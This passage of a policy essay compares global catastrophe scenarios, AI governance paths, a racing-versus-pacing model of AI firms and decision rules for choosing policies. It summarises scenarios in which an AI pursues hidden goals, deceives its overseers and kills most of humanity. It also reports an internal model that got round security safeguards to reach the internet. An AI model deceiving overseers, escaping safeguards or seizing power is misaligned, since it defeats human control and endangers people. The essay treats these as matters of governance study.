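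The evidence on long-range forecasting partly supports the critics. Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. But predictability varies by subject. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so the results justify further testing but not assigning probabilities to scenarios for 2050.

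They also describe how some people average a hazard's yearly chances to estimate its chance over a longer period, a mistake that scenario writers could help to correct. If a nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance each year, these people put the chance of at least one in a century at 1 per cent, but it is 63 per cent if the years are independent. Over 25 years, roughly the span of the UN's scenarios, it is 22 per cent. People who dismiss a hazard because it is unlikely this year may take it more seriously in a story that covers a generation.

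The essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb raises a further objection to forecasting tournaments, which concerns catastrophes. A yes-or-no question about whether a pandemic will kill more than 10 million people has the same answer whether 11 million or 800 million die. If the chance of passing the threshold is 10 per cent, the expected toll is 2 million when such pandemics kill 20 million on average and 40 million when they kill 400 million. Taleb (2023) points out that the number of events above a threshold can even fall while their impact grows, so skill at the yes-or-no question does not protect anyone from the extreme case. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), replying to an earlier version of this criticism, say they designed their tournaments to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions that could be resolved quickly, and never meant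 them to measure such extremes.

Question clusters avoid part of this difficulty because they track whether a scenario is getting closer without measuring its damage. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that short-term forecasts help with extreme risks only if the forecast events are true precursors and imply something that policymakers can do. Cooperation probably has such precursors, since treaties and budgets change in public over several years, but a laboratory accident that starts a pandemic may have none. It therefore makes sense to assign probabilities to changes in cooperation over the next two or three years, and to treat the hazards as scenarios that a government prepares for even when it cannot say how likely they are.

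### From students to diplomats

Most of the experiments tested people who were not much like diplomats. The students had no stake in the outcome. The transport experts were closer, because they were senior and knew that a public agency would use their answers. But they were not accountable for their recommendations, and they were judging roads and ports, which they understood well. Nobody has comparable experience of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Diplomats also work under instructions, so an ambassador who is persuaded by a scenario to support a vaccine-sharing treaty may still have to vote against it.

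Tetlock's political experts are the closest match in subject, and their result is the most worrying. Like diplomats, they knew the countries concerned and could invent convincing ways for events to unfold, and that ability probably made their errors worse. But a foreign ministry can make its staff check that their probabilities add up, and can repeat the exercise every year. Phadnis and colleagues note that a one-day workshop may not show what happens at companies such as Shell, which use scenarios continually.

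The UN's readers do not get even a one-day workshop. Before publishing its next set of scenarios, the UN could cheaply test how reading the storylines alone affects judgement. It could randomly give some officials the four scenarios, others a plain briefing on the same risks and the rest nothing, then ask all of them to estimate probabilities and divide a fixed budget. Repeating the questions a year later, and checking what the officials' ministries had funded, would begin to test the claim about earlier action.

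## AI futures arranged by cooperation

AI is not the lead hazard in any of the UN's four scenarios, although the survey put it among the 11 Global Vulnerabilities. It is a monitoring tool in Breakdown, a benefit of cooperation in Progress, and one of several new technologies "safely integrated across sectors and regions" in Breakthrough. Status Quo never names AI, but somebody presumably used it to make the fake videos, which would make it the tool behind that scenario's lead hazard.

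No AI system in these storylines helps anyone build a weapon or acts against its developers' wishes. Progress comes closest to a warning, because its frontier technologies develop faster than the rules for them. The word "safely" in Breakthrough depends on a large assumption, that researchers will learn how to make very capable AI safe once countries work together. Cooperation can give researchers time and money, but it cannot guarantee success.

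### AI since the 2024 survey

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies by July 2026, warns that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems did that research, each generation could help build the next, and AI might advance too fast for anyone to control the results. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain".

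A scenario for 2050 in which AI is a monitoring aid assumes that AI will remain a tool for another quarter of a century. That could be right, but the UN neither states nor defends the assumption. If it is wrong, the other hazards change too. AI that designs vaccines would alter the course of the pandemic in Progress, and AI that finds and exploits software flaws would make the cyber failure in Breakthrough much harder to end within hours.

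The distant end date suits ice shelves and sea levels, which change over decades. But the most important decisions about AI may fall within the first five years, which the UN's storylines cover only briefly. Planners could keep 2050 for the slow hazards, add a separate set of AI scenarios that ends around 2030, and rewrite that set every year. Several groups have already written such sets.

### Four paths for governments

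*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. The responses differ in who controls AI development and how. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects that AI far more capable than people will cause human extinction unless something changes.

In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then use them. Development resumes only when researchers can justify confidence that it is safe, which might take decades. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and few rules. In Threat of Sabotage, countries go slowly because each expects its rivals to disrupt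 any project that gets too far ahead.

Barnett and Scher rate each path for four dangers. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions, such as a worldwide authoritarian regime, become permanent.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
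| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |

Off Switch and Halt belongs at the strong end of the cooperation axis. The US National Project is harder to place because the US government works closely with its companies but competes with other governments.

Threat of Sabotage fits this arrangement worst. Barnett and Scher list "limited cooperation needed" among its advantages, yet they rate it safer than Light-Touch for both misuse and loss of control. It also carries a higher risk of war. A world could therefore reduce some AI dangers without moving towards Breakthrough, just because its governments feared one another. This restraint would be fragile because projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them, and nobody knows whether such a level exists.

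The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, without probabilities, and both writers openly favour the halt. The four paths are also partly stages, since one may lead to another. Barnett and Scher do not expect Light-Touch to last, because they think governments will want more control as AI gains military value, and they hope that a standoff based on sabotage could lead to an agreed off switch.

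### AI 2027 and AI 2040

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells one story with two endings. A fictional American company automates its research while a Chinese rival follows close behind. The story branches in October 2027, when staff find signs that the newest system is pursuing goals of its own, and a small committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

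In the race ending, the committee continues development. The system designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and rebuilds the technology so that people can monitor it. Humanity survives and prospers, although a handful of people hold enormous power.

Neither ending is easy to place on the cooperation axis, because the decisive choice happens inside one country and the United States and China reach an agreement in both endings. In the race ending, AI systems on the two sides arrange the agreement to deceive the humans, so an observer counting treaties would see cooperation increase shortly before the catastrophe.

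The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) starts from a future its authors want. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an ambitious proposal for an international effort to control how fast AI advances. The main branching point is whether the United States and China can agree to slow down. If talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, the group falls back on Plan B. Under that plan, the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

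Plan A is near the strong end of the axis and Plan B is nearer the weak end, so this set fits the axis better than the others do. But its cooperation may depend on threats. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), cites *AI 2040* among works that outline how the threat of destroying a rival's data centres could sustain a deal between the two countries. Sabotage is a means of enforcing an agreement here, whereas Barnett and Scher treat it as an alternative to one.

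In Plan A, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues have since suggested that the opposite order may be more realistic. They argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and fewer secrets to steal.

### Five worlds for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published five AI scenarios for 2030 around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Each scenario combines different outcomes for five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and the state of international relations. The scenarios therefore have no single branching point.

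In Unpredictable Advanced AI, developers release powerful open models that cause serious harm through accidents and misuse. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, companies profit from automation and the public turns against it. In AI "Wild West", authorities cannot keep up with the many moderately capable systems, some built for crime. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a highly capable system spreads through the economy before anyone can evaluate it fully. In AI Disappoints, progress is slow and investors lose interest.

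International relations are only one of the five ingredients, so the worlds don't fall into a natural order by level of cooperation. AI Disappoints could occur under friendly or hostile governments, and diplomacy would not be the reason its dangers were mild. This usefully corrects the UN's set, in which good outcomes always come with cooperation. The office's work also shows how quickly AI scenarios become outdated. AI Disappoints was a reasonable possibility in 2023, but by late 2026 it was very hard to reconcile with what AI could already do.

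### A model of racing and pacing

Each of these writers decides how much rivals will cooperate and then describes the consequences. Fudenberg and Koh reverse the question. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow AI development to a safe pace without a government making them do so. Their model has four parts:

- Capability is how advanced a firm's AI is. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead.
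- The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is more than 0 but less than 1.
- The disaster hazard, λ, is the rate at which disaster strikes. It is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold it is positive, and it stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
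- Payoffs are each firm's future profits, discounted at a rate r and weighted by the chance that no disaster has happened yet. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β.

Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together, with profits growing at a net rate of α − β. If they race, they get this full rate and accept the hazard. They can instead pace themselves, advancing only as fast as the threshold allows, which slows profit growth but eliminates the danger.

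Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard is constant above it. The value of each course, as a multiple of current yearly profit, is then:

Pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

With net profit growth of 0.10, a safety speed of 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10. Racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ), where λ is the annual hazard rate of disaster. The two are equal when λ is 0.05, roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year.

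That calculation compares two joint futures, but each firm can choose only its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone, and find two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.05 in the example. This is also the hazard at which the joint payoffs are equal. The two match because a firm that starts level with its rival can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the rival does, so it will keep pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much.

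The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, instead determines whether a firm that is slightly ahead should slow down if its rival will race regardless. Slowing to the threshold's speed costs the leader (1 − g)α in profit growth but spares it the hazard until the rival catches up. The decision therefore depends on α itself, not just on the net figure. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, the upper cutoff is 0.15.

| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Possible equilibria |
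|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | Only racing |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Both |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Both |
| 0.20 | 4 | 10 | Only pacing |

"Only racing" means that firms cannot sustain permanent pacing below the lower cutoff. Ruling out every other arrangement, such as taking turns to advance, would require firms to discount the future much more heavily than they do in this example.

Diplomacy matters most in the middle region, between the two cutoffs. At a hazard of 0.10, both firms would be 50 per cent better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to race. A credible public commitment might be enough to move them from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one, because neither would then want to break it. Below the lower cutoff, promises have no effect, and somebody would have to change the payoffs, for example by fining firms that race. The gap between the cutoffs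 is (1 − g)β, so firms that take more business from each other can get stuck in a harmful race over a wider range of hazards.

Making AI less dangerous does not always help. If the hazard fell from 0.10 to 0.04, racing would be worth 11.1 and pacing would collapse. The firms would be content, but the public would face a 33 per cent chance of disaster within ten years instead of none. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. Faster safety research has a more reliable effect. Raising the safety speed from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.02 and 0.06, so at a hazard of 0.10 pacing can last but racing cannot.

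If the frontier is already above the threshold, firms have to pause while safety research catches up, and they remain exposed to the hazard as they wait. At a hazard of 0.10, two evenly matched firms in this example would pause for up to about 3.2 years. If safety research needed longer, they would race.

### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly starts to race can build a lead before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but it cannot go faster than full speed, so the first firm keeps its lead and the extra profit until a disaster occurs.

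Whatever the lag, pacing always fails when the hazard is below the lower cutoff and can always hold when it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag, which with the numbers used above is about 5.8 years at a hazard of 0.10 but only one year at 0.06. The exact figures depend on invented profit rates, but they show that an agreement can withstand less secrecy the closer the firms are to preferring a race. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

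They also assume that an AI model poses no danger until its developer deploys it. But Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. If hidden AI models are dangerous, transparency is even more valuable than their model implies.

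Two other omissions make pacing look harder than it is. Firms in the model cannot speed up safety research by spending more on it, though real ones can. A leader's pause also has no effect on how fast its rival can develop, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese companies to slow down when American ones do. Other simplifications make pacing look easier. Both firms know the hazard and exactly where the threshold lies, while real developers disagree about both, and a firm that thinks the hazard is 0.02 will race against one that thinks it is 0.20. The model also has only two firms, so no newcomer can break the arrangement.

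Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. This extension needs more caution than they give it, because a government that fears military defeat may accept a danger that would persuade a company to slow down.

### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Second, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in.

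Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

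On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proposals. Amodei called for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

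In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Companies would have to demonstrate their safeguards before each increase in AI capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

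In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, OpenAI wants to limit the level of capability, while Amodei's waiting period would limit its speed. This matters because the hazard depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold. If capability grows at a speed of 1 and safety at 0.5, slowing capability to 0.9 still leaves the gap widening every year. A ceiling tied to safety would stop the gap from growing if someone could measure both and companies complied. OpenAI's proposal is therefore closer to pacing in the model, but it was only a proposal, while Anthropic had accepted a small but real delay.

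### How much time the measures buy

Most estimates of the effect come from the AI Futures Project and its model of how AI progress might accelerate. Lifland calculates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the company's other research continues. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

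| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
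| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods gain little time because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

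These figures are uncertain, and the agreement between them is weak evidence because the waiting-period estimates all come from one model. Lifland also thinks the 2-to-3-day figure is slightly too low. The figure measures only part of what Anthropic wanted from the delay in training, which was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. If the six-week delay prevented a theft of the weights, it would have been worth far more than three days.

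Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects the approach altogether. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 when the driver should stop. The comparison is persuasive only if the edge is near and nobody can find out where it is. Amodei believes developers can learn to build AI safely as they go, and he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

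The disagreement depends largely on how long safety research will take. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If safety research takes less time than that, the United States could slow down alone and still keep its lead. Lifland thinks it will take many years, which would make a deal with China necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the time required, so a government would be wise to negotiate early, while it would still have other options if talks failed.

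### Where late 2026 falls on the axis

The UN's labels do not describe these months well. Joint action had "improved", in that company leaders agreed in principle, but it was also "uncoordinated" because each company chose its own measures. The United States and China moved towards sharing information about incidents while still competing over chips, the kind of mixture that critics of a single axis of cooperation expect.

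The actual delays came from companies acting without a shared agreement. OpenAI stopped after an incident, and Anthropic stopped as a precaution. Parekh also recalls that in June the US government ordered Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days. A scale of cooperation would not measure any of this restraint, although for a few weeks it probably affected AI development more than any joint statement did. Restraint and cooperation therefore need separate measures. A useful indicator of restraint would be the share of computing power that each company devotes to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose this share and independent auditors to check it.

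Some critics doubt that closer cooperation between AI companies and governments would serve the public. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. The concern is reasonable, because large companies can afford audits, evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, and an agreement between rivals to develop more slowly looks much like a cartel. Altman and Brockman themselves write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

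Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot show whether coordinated pacing would shield leading firms from competition, because it includes no new entrants. In the model, firms that pace their development give up profit growth and gain only by avoiding disaster, whereas a cartel raises its members' profits. The risk to competition also depends on the rule. A ceiling on the most capable systems would restrain the leaders and let others catch up. Mandatory evaluators and licences could protect the leaders and hold others back if they applied to every developer. Legislators could reduce that risk by applying the rules only above a stated threshold of capability or computing power, and by having someone other than the leading companies set it.

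## Comparing policies across scenarios

A minister deciding what to fund doesn't know which of four scenarios to plan for, so analysts test the same policies in every scenario. They list the policies a government could adopt, score how well each would do in each scenario, and apply a decision rule, which is a fixed method for choosing a policy from the scores. The rule matters as much as the scores, because two sensible rules can lead to different choices from the same scores.

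### Four rules and one table

This example uses invented scores to compare three policies, of which a government can afford only one. A verification treaty would let inspectors check that laboratories and AI developers in every member state keep to agreed safety limits. National resilience means stockpiles, spare hospital beds and backup networks at home. Shared incident reporting means governments would quickly tell one another about outbreaks, cyberattacks and AI failures. A score of 0 means a policy is no better than doing nothing, and 10 is the maximum. The scores take each policy's cost into account.

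| Policy | Breakdown | Status Quo | Progress | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification treaty | 0 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| National resilience | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shared incident reporting | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The treaty is useless in Breakdown because states would ignore it. Resilience is slightly more useful there than in the other scenarios, since the country has nobody else to rely on. Incident reporting still has some value because a few allies would probably keep warning one another.

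The worst-case rule picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 0 for the treaty, 5 for resilience and 3 for incident reporting, so the rule picks resilience. The rule suits a government that could not survive a bad result. However, it ignores all other scores, so it would still pick resilience even if incident reporting scored 10 in the other three scenarios.

Under the minimax-regret rule, the analyst picks the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between what it achieves and what the best available policy would have achieved in that scenario.

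| Policy | Breakdown | Status Quo | Progress | Breakthrough | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification treaty | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| National resilience | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Shared incident reporting | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Incident reporting ranks first because its score is never far below the best policy's in any scenario. It also ranks first under the equal-weight rule, which averages the four scores, with 5.75 compared with 5.25 for resilience and 4.75 for the treaty.

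A no-regret rule accepts any policy that beats doing nothing in every scenario. Resilience and incident reporting both pass, but the treaty fails because it scores 0 in Breakdown. The name is a little misleading, since incident reporting passes despite a regret of 3 in Breakdown. A government that adopted incident reporting would be better off than if it had done nothing, but it might well wish it had bought stockpiles instead. The rule is therefore more useful for eliminating policies than for choosing among those that remain.

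### How easily the choice changes

Averaging the scores is equivalent to giving each scenario a 25 per cent chance, so the result depends on how many scenarios of each kind the writers included. Suppose they split Breakdown into two storylines, one that opens with collapsing ice shelves and one with failed harvests, and every policy scores the same in both. Resilience now totals 27 and incident reporting 26, so the equal-weight rule switches to resilience even though nobody has learned anything new.

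Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding a policy none of the rules would choose can change its result. Suppose an official proposes sealing off the country's computer networks, which scores 10 in Breakdown but only 2, 1 and 0 in the other scenarios. This raises the best available score in Breakdown from 6 to 10, so incident reporting's regret there rises from 3 to 7. The largest regret for resilience stays at 5, so minimax regret now selects resilience. An official who wanted stockpiles could therefore get them by adding a bad policy to the list.

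The worst-case rule only requires ranking outcomes from worst to best, but the minimax-regret and equal-weight rules subtract or add scores, so a 3-point gap has to mean the same thing everywhere in the table. That may not be true for catastrophic risks. The 3 points between resilience and incident reporting could represent millions of lives in Breakdown but a faster economic recovery in Breakthrough. Scoring deaths and income separately would avoid this problem, but the government would then have to weigh one against the other.

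Governments can also split their budget between policies. If benefits rise in proportion to spending, putting five-sixths into incident reporting and one-sixth into resilience cuts the largest regret from 3 to 2.5, the lowest possible with any mix of the three policies.

In the UN's own scenarios, the main hazard changes along with the level of cooperation, so a policy may score well in Breakthrough just because it suits a cyber failure.

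### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, the RAND analysts who consider the question of what the future will bring unanswerable, set out a more demanding procedure in 2003. Robust Decision Making starts from a policy and looks for the futures in which it fails:

1. Analysts and decision-makers agree on the policies, the goals, the main uncertainties and a computer model that connects them.
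2. They run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertainties.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a policy misses its goals.
4. They change the policy to cope with those conditions, or choose signposts, which are observable events that would tell the government to change course. Then they run the model again.

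The aim is to find a robust policy, which performs acceptably across many scenarios, whether or not it is the best in any of them. The choice depends heavily on what score counts as acceptable. If a score of 5 is acceptable in the invented table, resilience passes in all four scenarios, incident reporting in three and the treaty in two. If the government requires a 7, resilience passes in none and the other two policies pass in two each.

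The search for failure conditions works even on a table this small. If the other three scenarios share the remaining weight equally, incident reporting has a higher weighted average than resilience unless Breakdown's weight exceeds about 36 per cent. The treaty beats incident reporting only if Breakthrough is more than one and a half times as likely as Breakdown and Status Quo combined. A minister who refuses to put a number on Breakdown may still be willing to judge whether its chance is above or below 36 per cent. This partly settles the dispute between planners who reject probabilities and forecasters who demand them, because the analyst asks for a probability only where it would change the decision.

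Scenario planning usually starts with the scenarios, as the UN's writers did with their four futures. Robust Decision Making instead ends by identifying which scenarios are worth writing up. These describe the conditions under which a policy fails, so each one is relevant to the decision.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this "monitor-and-adapt" approach with "predict-then-act", in which governments rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the highest-ranked. The paper cites US defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection as examples of monitor-and-adapt planning, and UK pandemic planning as an example of predict-then-act. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for asymptomatic spread, so they worked poorly against COVID-19.

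A drawback of Robust Decision Making is that it needs a model that can show how a policy fails. Dutch engineers can calculate when water will overtop a dyke, but nobody has an equally trusted model of how a treaty fails. Running a poor model through 10,000 futures would only repeat its errors in each one.

### When the policy changes the scenario

A table that scores policies in each scenario assumes that the government's choice does not affect which scenario arrives. This is reasonable for a sea wall, since building one does not make storms rarer, but not for a treaty when the scenarios are arranged by level of cooperation. Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask analysts to separate uncertainties, which the decision-maker cannot control, from levers, which the decision-maker can. Joint action is both in this case, because it is the policy being judged and also the feature that defines the scenarios.

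The treaty's scores illustrate the problem. Its 0 in Breakdown follows almost from the definition of that scenario, because an agreement that depends on cooperation can do nothing once cooperation has collapsed. Its 10 in Breakthrough is also suspect. States that cooperate so closely may already inspect one another's laboratories, in which case a new treaty would add little, and the scorer may be crediting it with the benefits of existing cooperation.

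A planner who applies the worst-case rule then rejects the treaty because it fails in the world it is meant to prevent. Fire inspections would fail the same test, since they don't help once a building is burning. Supporters of a treaty can make the opposite mistake and judge it only by Breakthrough, as though signing it would guarantee that future. The UN comes close to this mistake when it asks policymakers which of its futures the world will choose.

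The repair is to ask two questions separately: what does the policy achieve within each scenario, and how does it change the chance of reaching each scenario? The answer to the second question is worth something only if some scenarios are better to live in than others, so the analyst also has to value each world without the policy. For policy a and scenario s:

Total gain = Σ p_a(s) × v_a(s) + Σ [p_a(s) − p_0(s)] × W(s)

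Here v_a(s) is the policy's score in scenario s, p_a(s) is the chance of the scenario if the government adopts the policy, p_0(s) is its chance if the government does nothing, and W(s) is the value of the scenario without the policy. An ordinary score table leaves out the second sum.

The next numbers are also invented. The four names now stand for bands of cooperation that together cover every possible level, so their probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

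| | Breakdown | Status Quo | Progress | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if the government does nothing | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Value of the world without the policy | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

If no policy changed these chances, resilience would gain 5.3, incident reporting 5.1 and the treaty only 3.2. If the treaty moves some probability from Breakdown to Progress, each percentage point adds 0.47 to its total, 0.40 because Progress is a better world than Breakdown and 0.07 because the treaty scores higher there. The treaty overtakes resilience once it moves about 4.5 points. The case for pursuing it therefore depends on whether it would cut the chance of Breakdown from 30 per cent to roughly 25.

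People who disagree can say which assumptions they would change. A sceptic might say that talks are as likely to collapse as to succeed, that success would shift ten percentage points of probability towards Progress, and that a public failure would shift five back. The expected shift is then 2.5 percentage points, which is too small to justify the treaty, even before counting the lack of any benefit within each scenario if the treaty goes unsigned. Another critic might value Progress at only 20 points above Breakdown, in which case the treaty would have to shift the probability by nearly 8 percentage points to be worthwhile.

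The other policies can also change how likely each scenario is. Countries that can look after themselves may see less reason to cooperate. If national resilience shifted one point of probability from Progress to Breakdown, its total would fall from 5.3 to 4.9, below that of incident reporting. Incident reporting would also overtake resilience if the habit of sharing warnings shifted half a point from Breakdown to Progress. Such small shifts can change the ranking because the scenarios differ in value by far more than any policy achieves within them.

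An advocate of a treaty can inflate its score by claiming that it would make cooperative scenarios much more likely, but the evidence that success in one area of cooperation spreads to others is weak. The table should list this effect on its own line, with reasons, so that critics can challenge it without reopening the other scores.

The worst-case and minimax-regret rules don't use probabilities, so they leave out the benefit of making Breakdown less likely. A planner who refuses to use any probabilities will therefore tend to favour shelters over prevention. A tolerable compromise is to ask only whether the treaty would lower the probability of Breakdown by more than about 4.5 percentage points, which requires a judgement about a threshold but no precise forecast.

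The problem is more serious for actors that can change the level of international cooperation. A small country that buys vaccines hardly affects that level and can treat the scenarios as fixed. The United States, China and the UN have too much influence to do so, and the UN wrote its scenarios for policymakers whose joint decisions determine how much the world cooperates.

### A trial on AI crises

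In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues in an AI governance programme run by Arcadia Impact published one of the few attempts to turn catastrophe scenarios into a ranked list of things a government should be able to do. They ask what a government would need if each crisis happened today, regardless of how likely it is.

The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. For each class they set three questions, each with two possible answers, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For biology, the questions were whether somebody intended the harm, whether that person or body had authority to use the AI, and whether access to it was concentrated or widespread. For loss of control, one question was whether AI had begun to improve itself. Four classes with eight combinations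 each would give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the most severe, so the collection is deliberately weighted towards disaster.

A capability is a function applied to a target, such as containing an AI model's deployment. The team listed 65 and set out to rate each one in every scenario. Raters first applied three yes-or-no gates:

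- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?

They then rated effectiveness and side effects separately, each from 1 to 3. Side effects range from money and effort alone to harm that lasts for years. To keep the ratings comparable, they divided each scenario into points in time and placed the capability at the earliest point where a need existed, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could reach its target.

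The team did not merge the ratings into one score, so it could apply different decision rules to the same table. It tried five, each of which calculates the share of scenarios in which a capability qualifies.

| Rule | A capability qualifies in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
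| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

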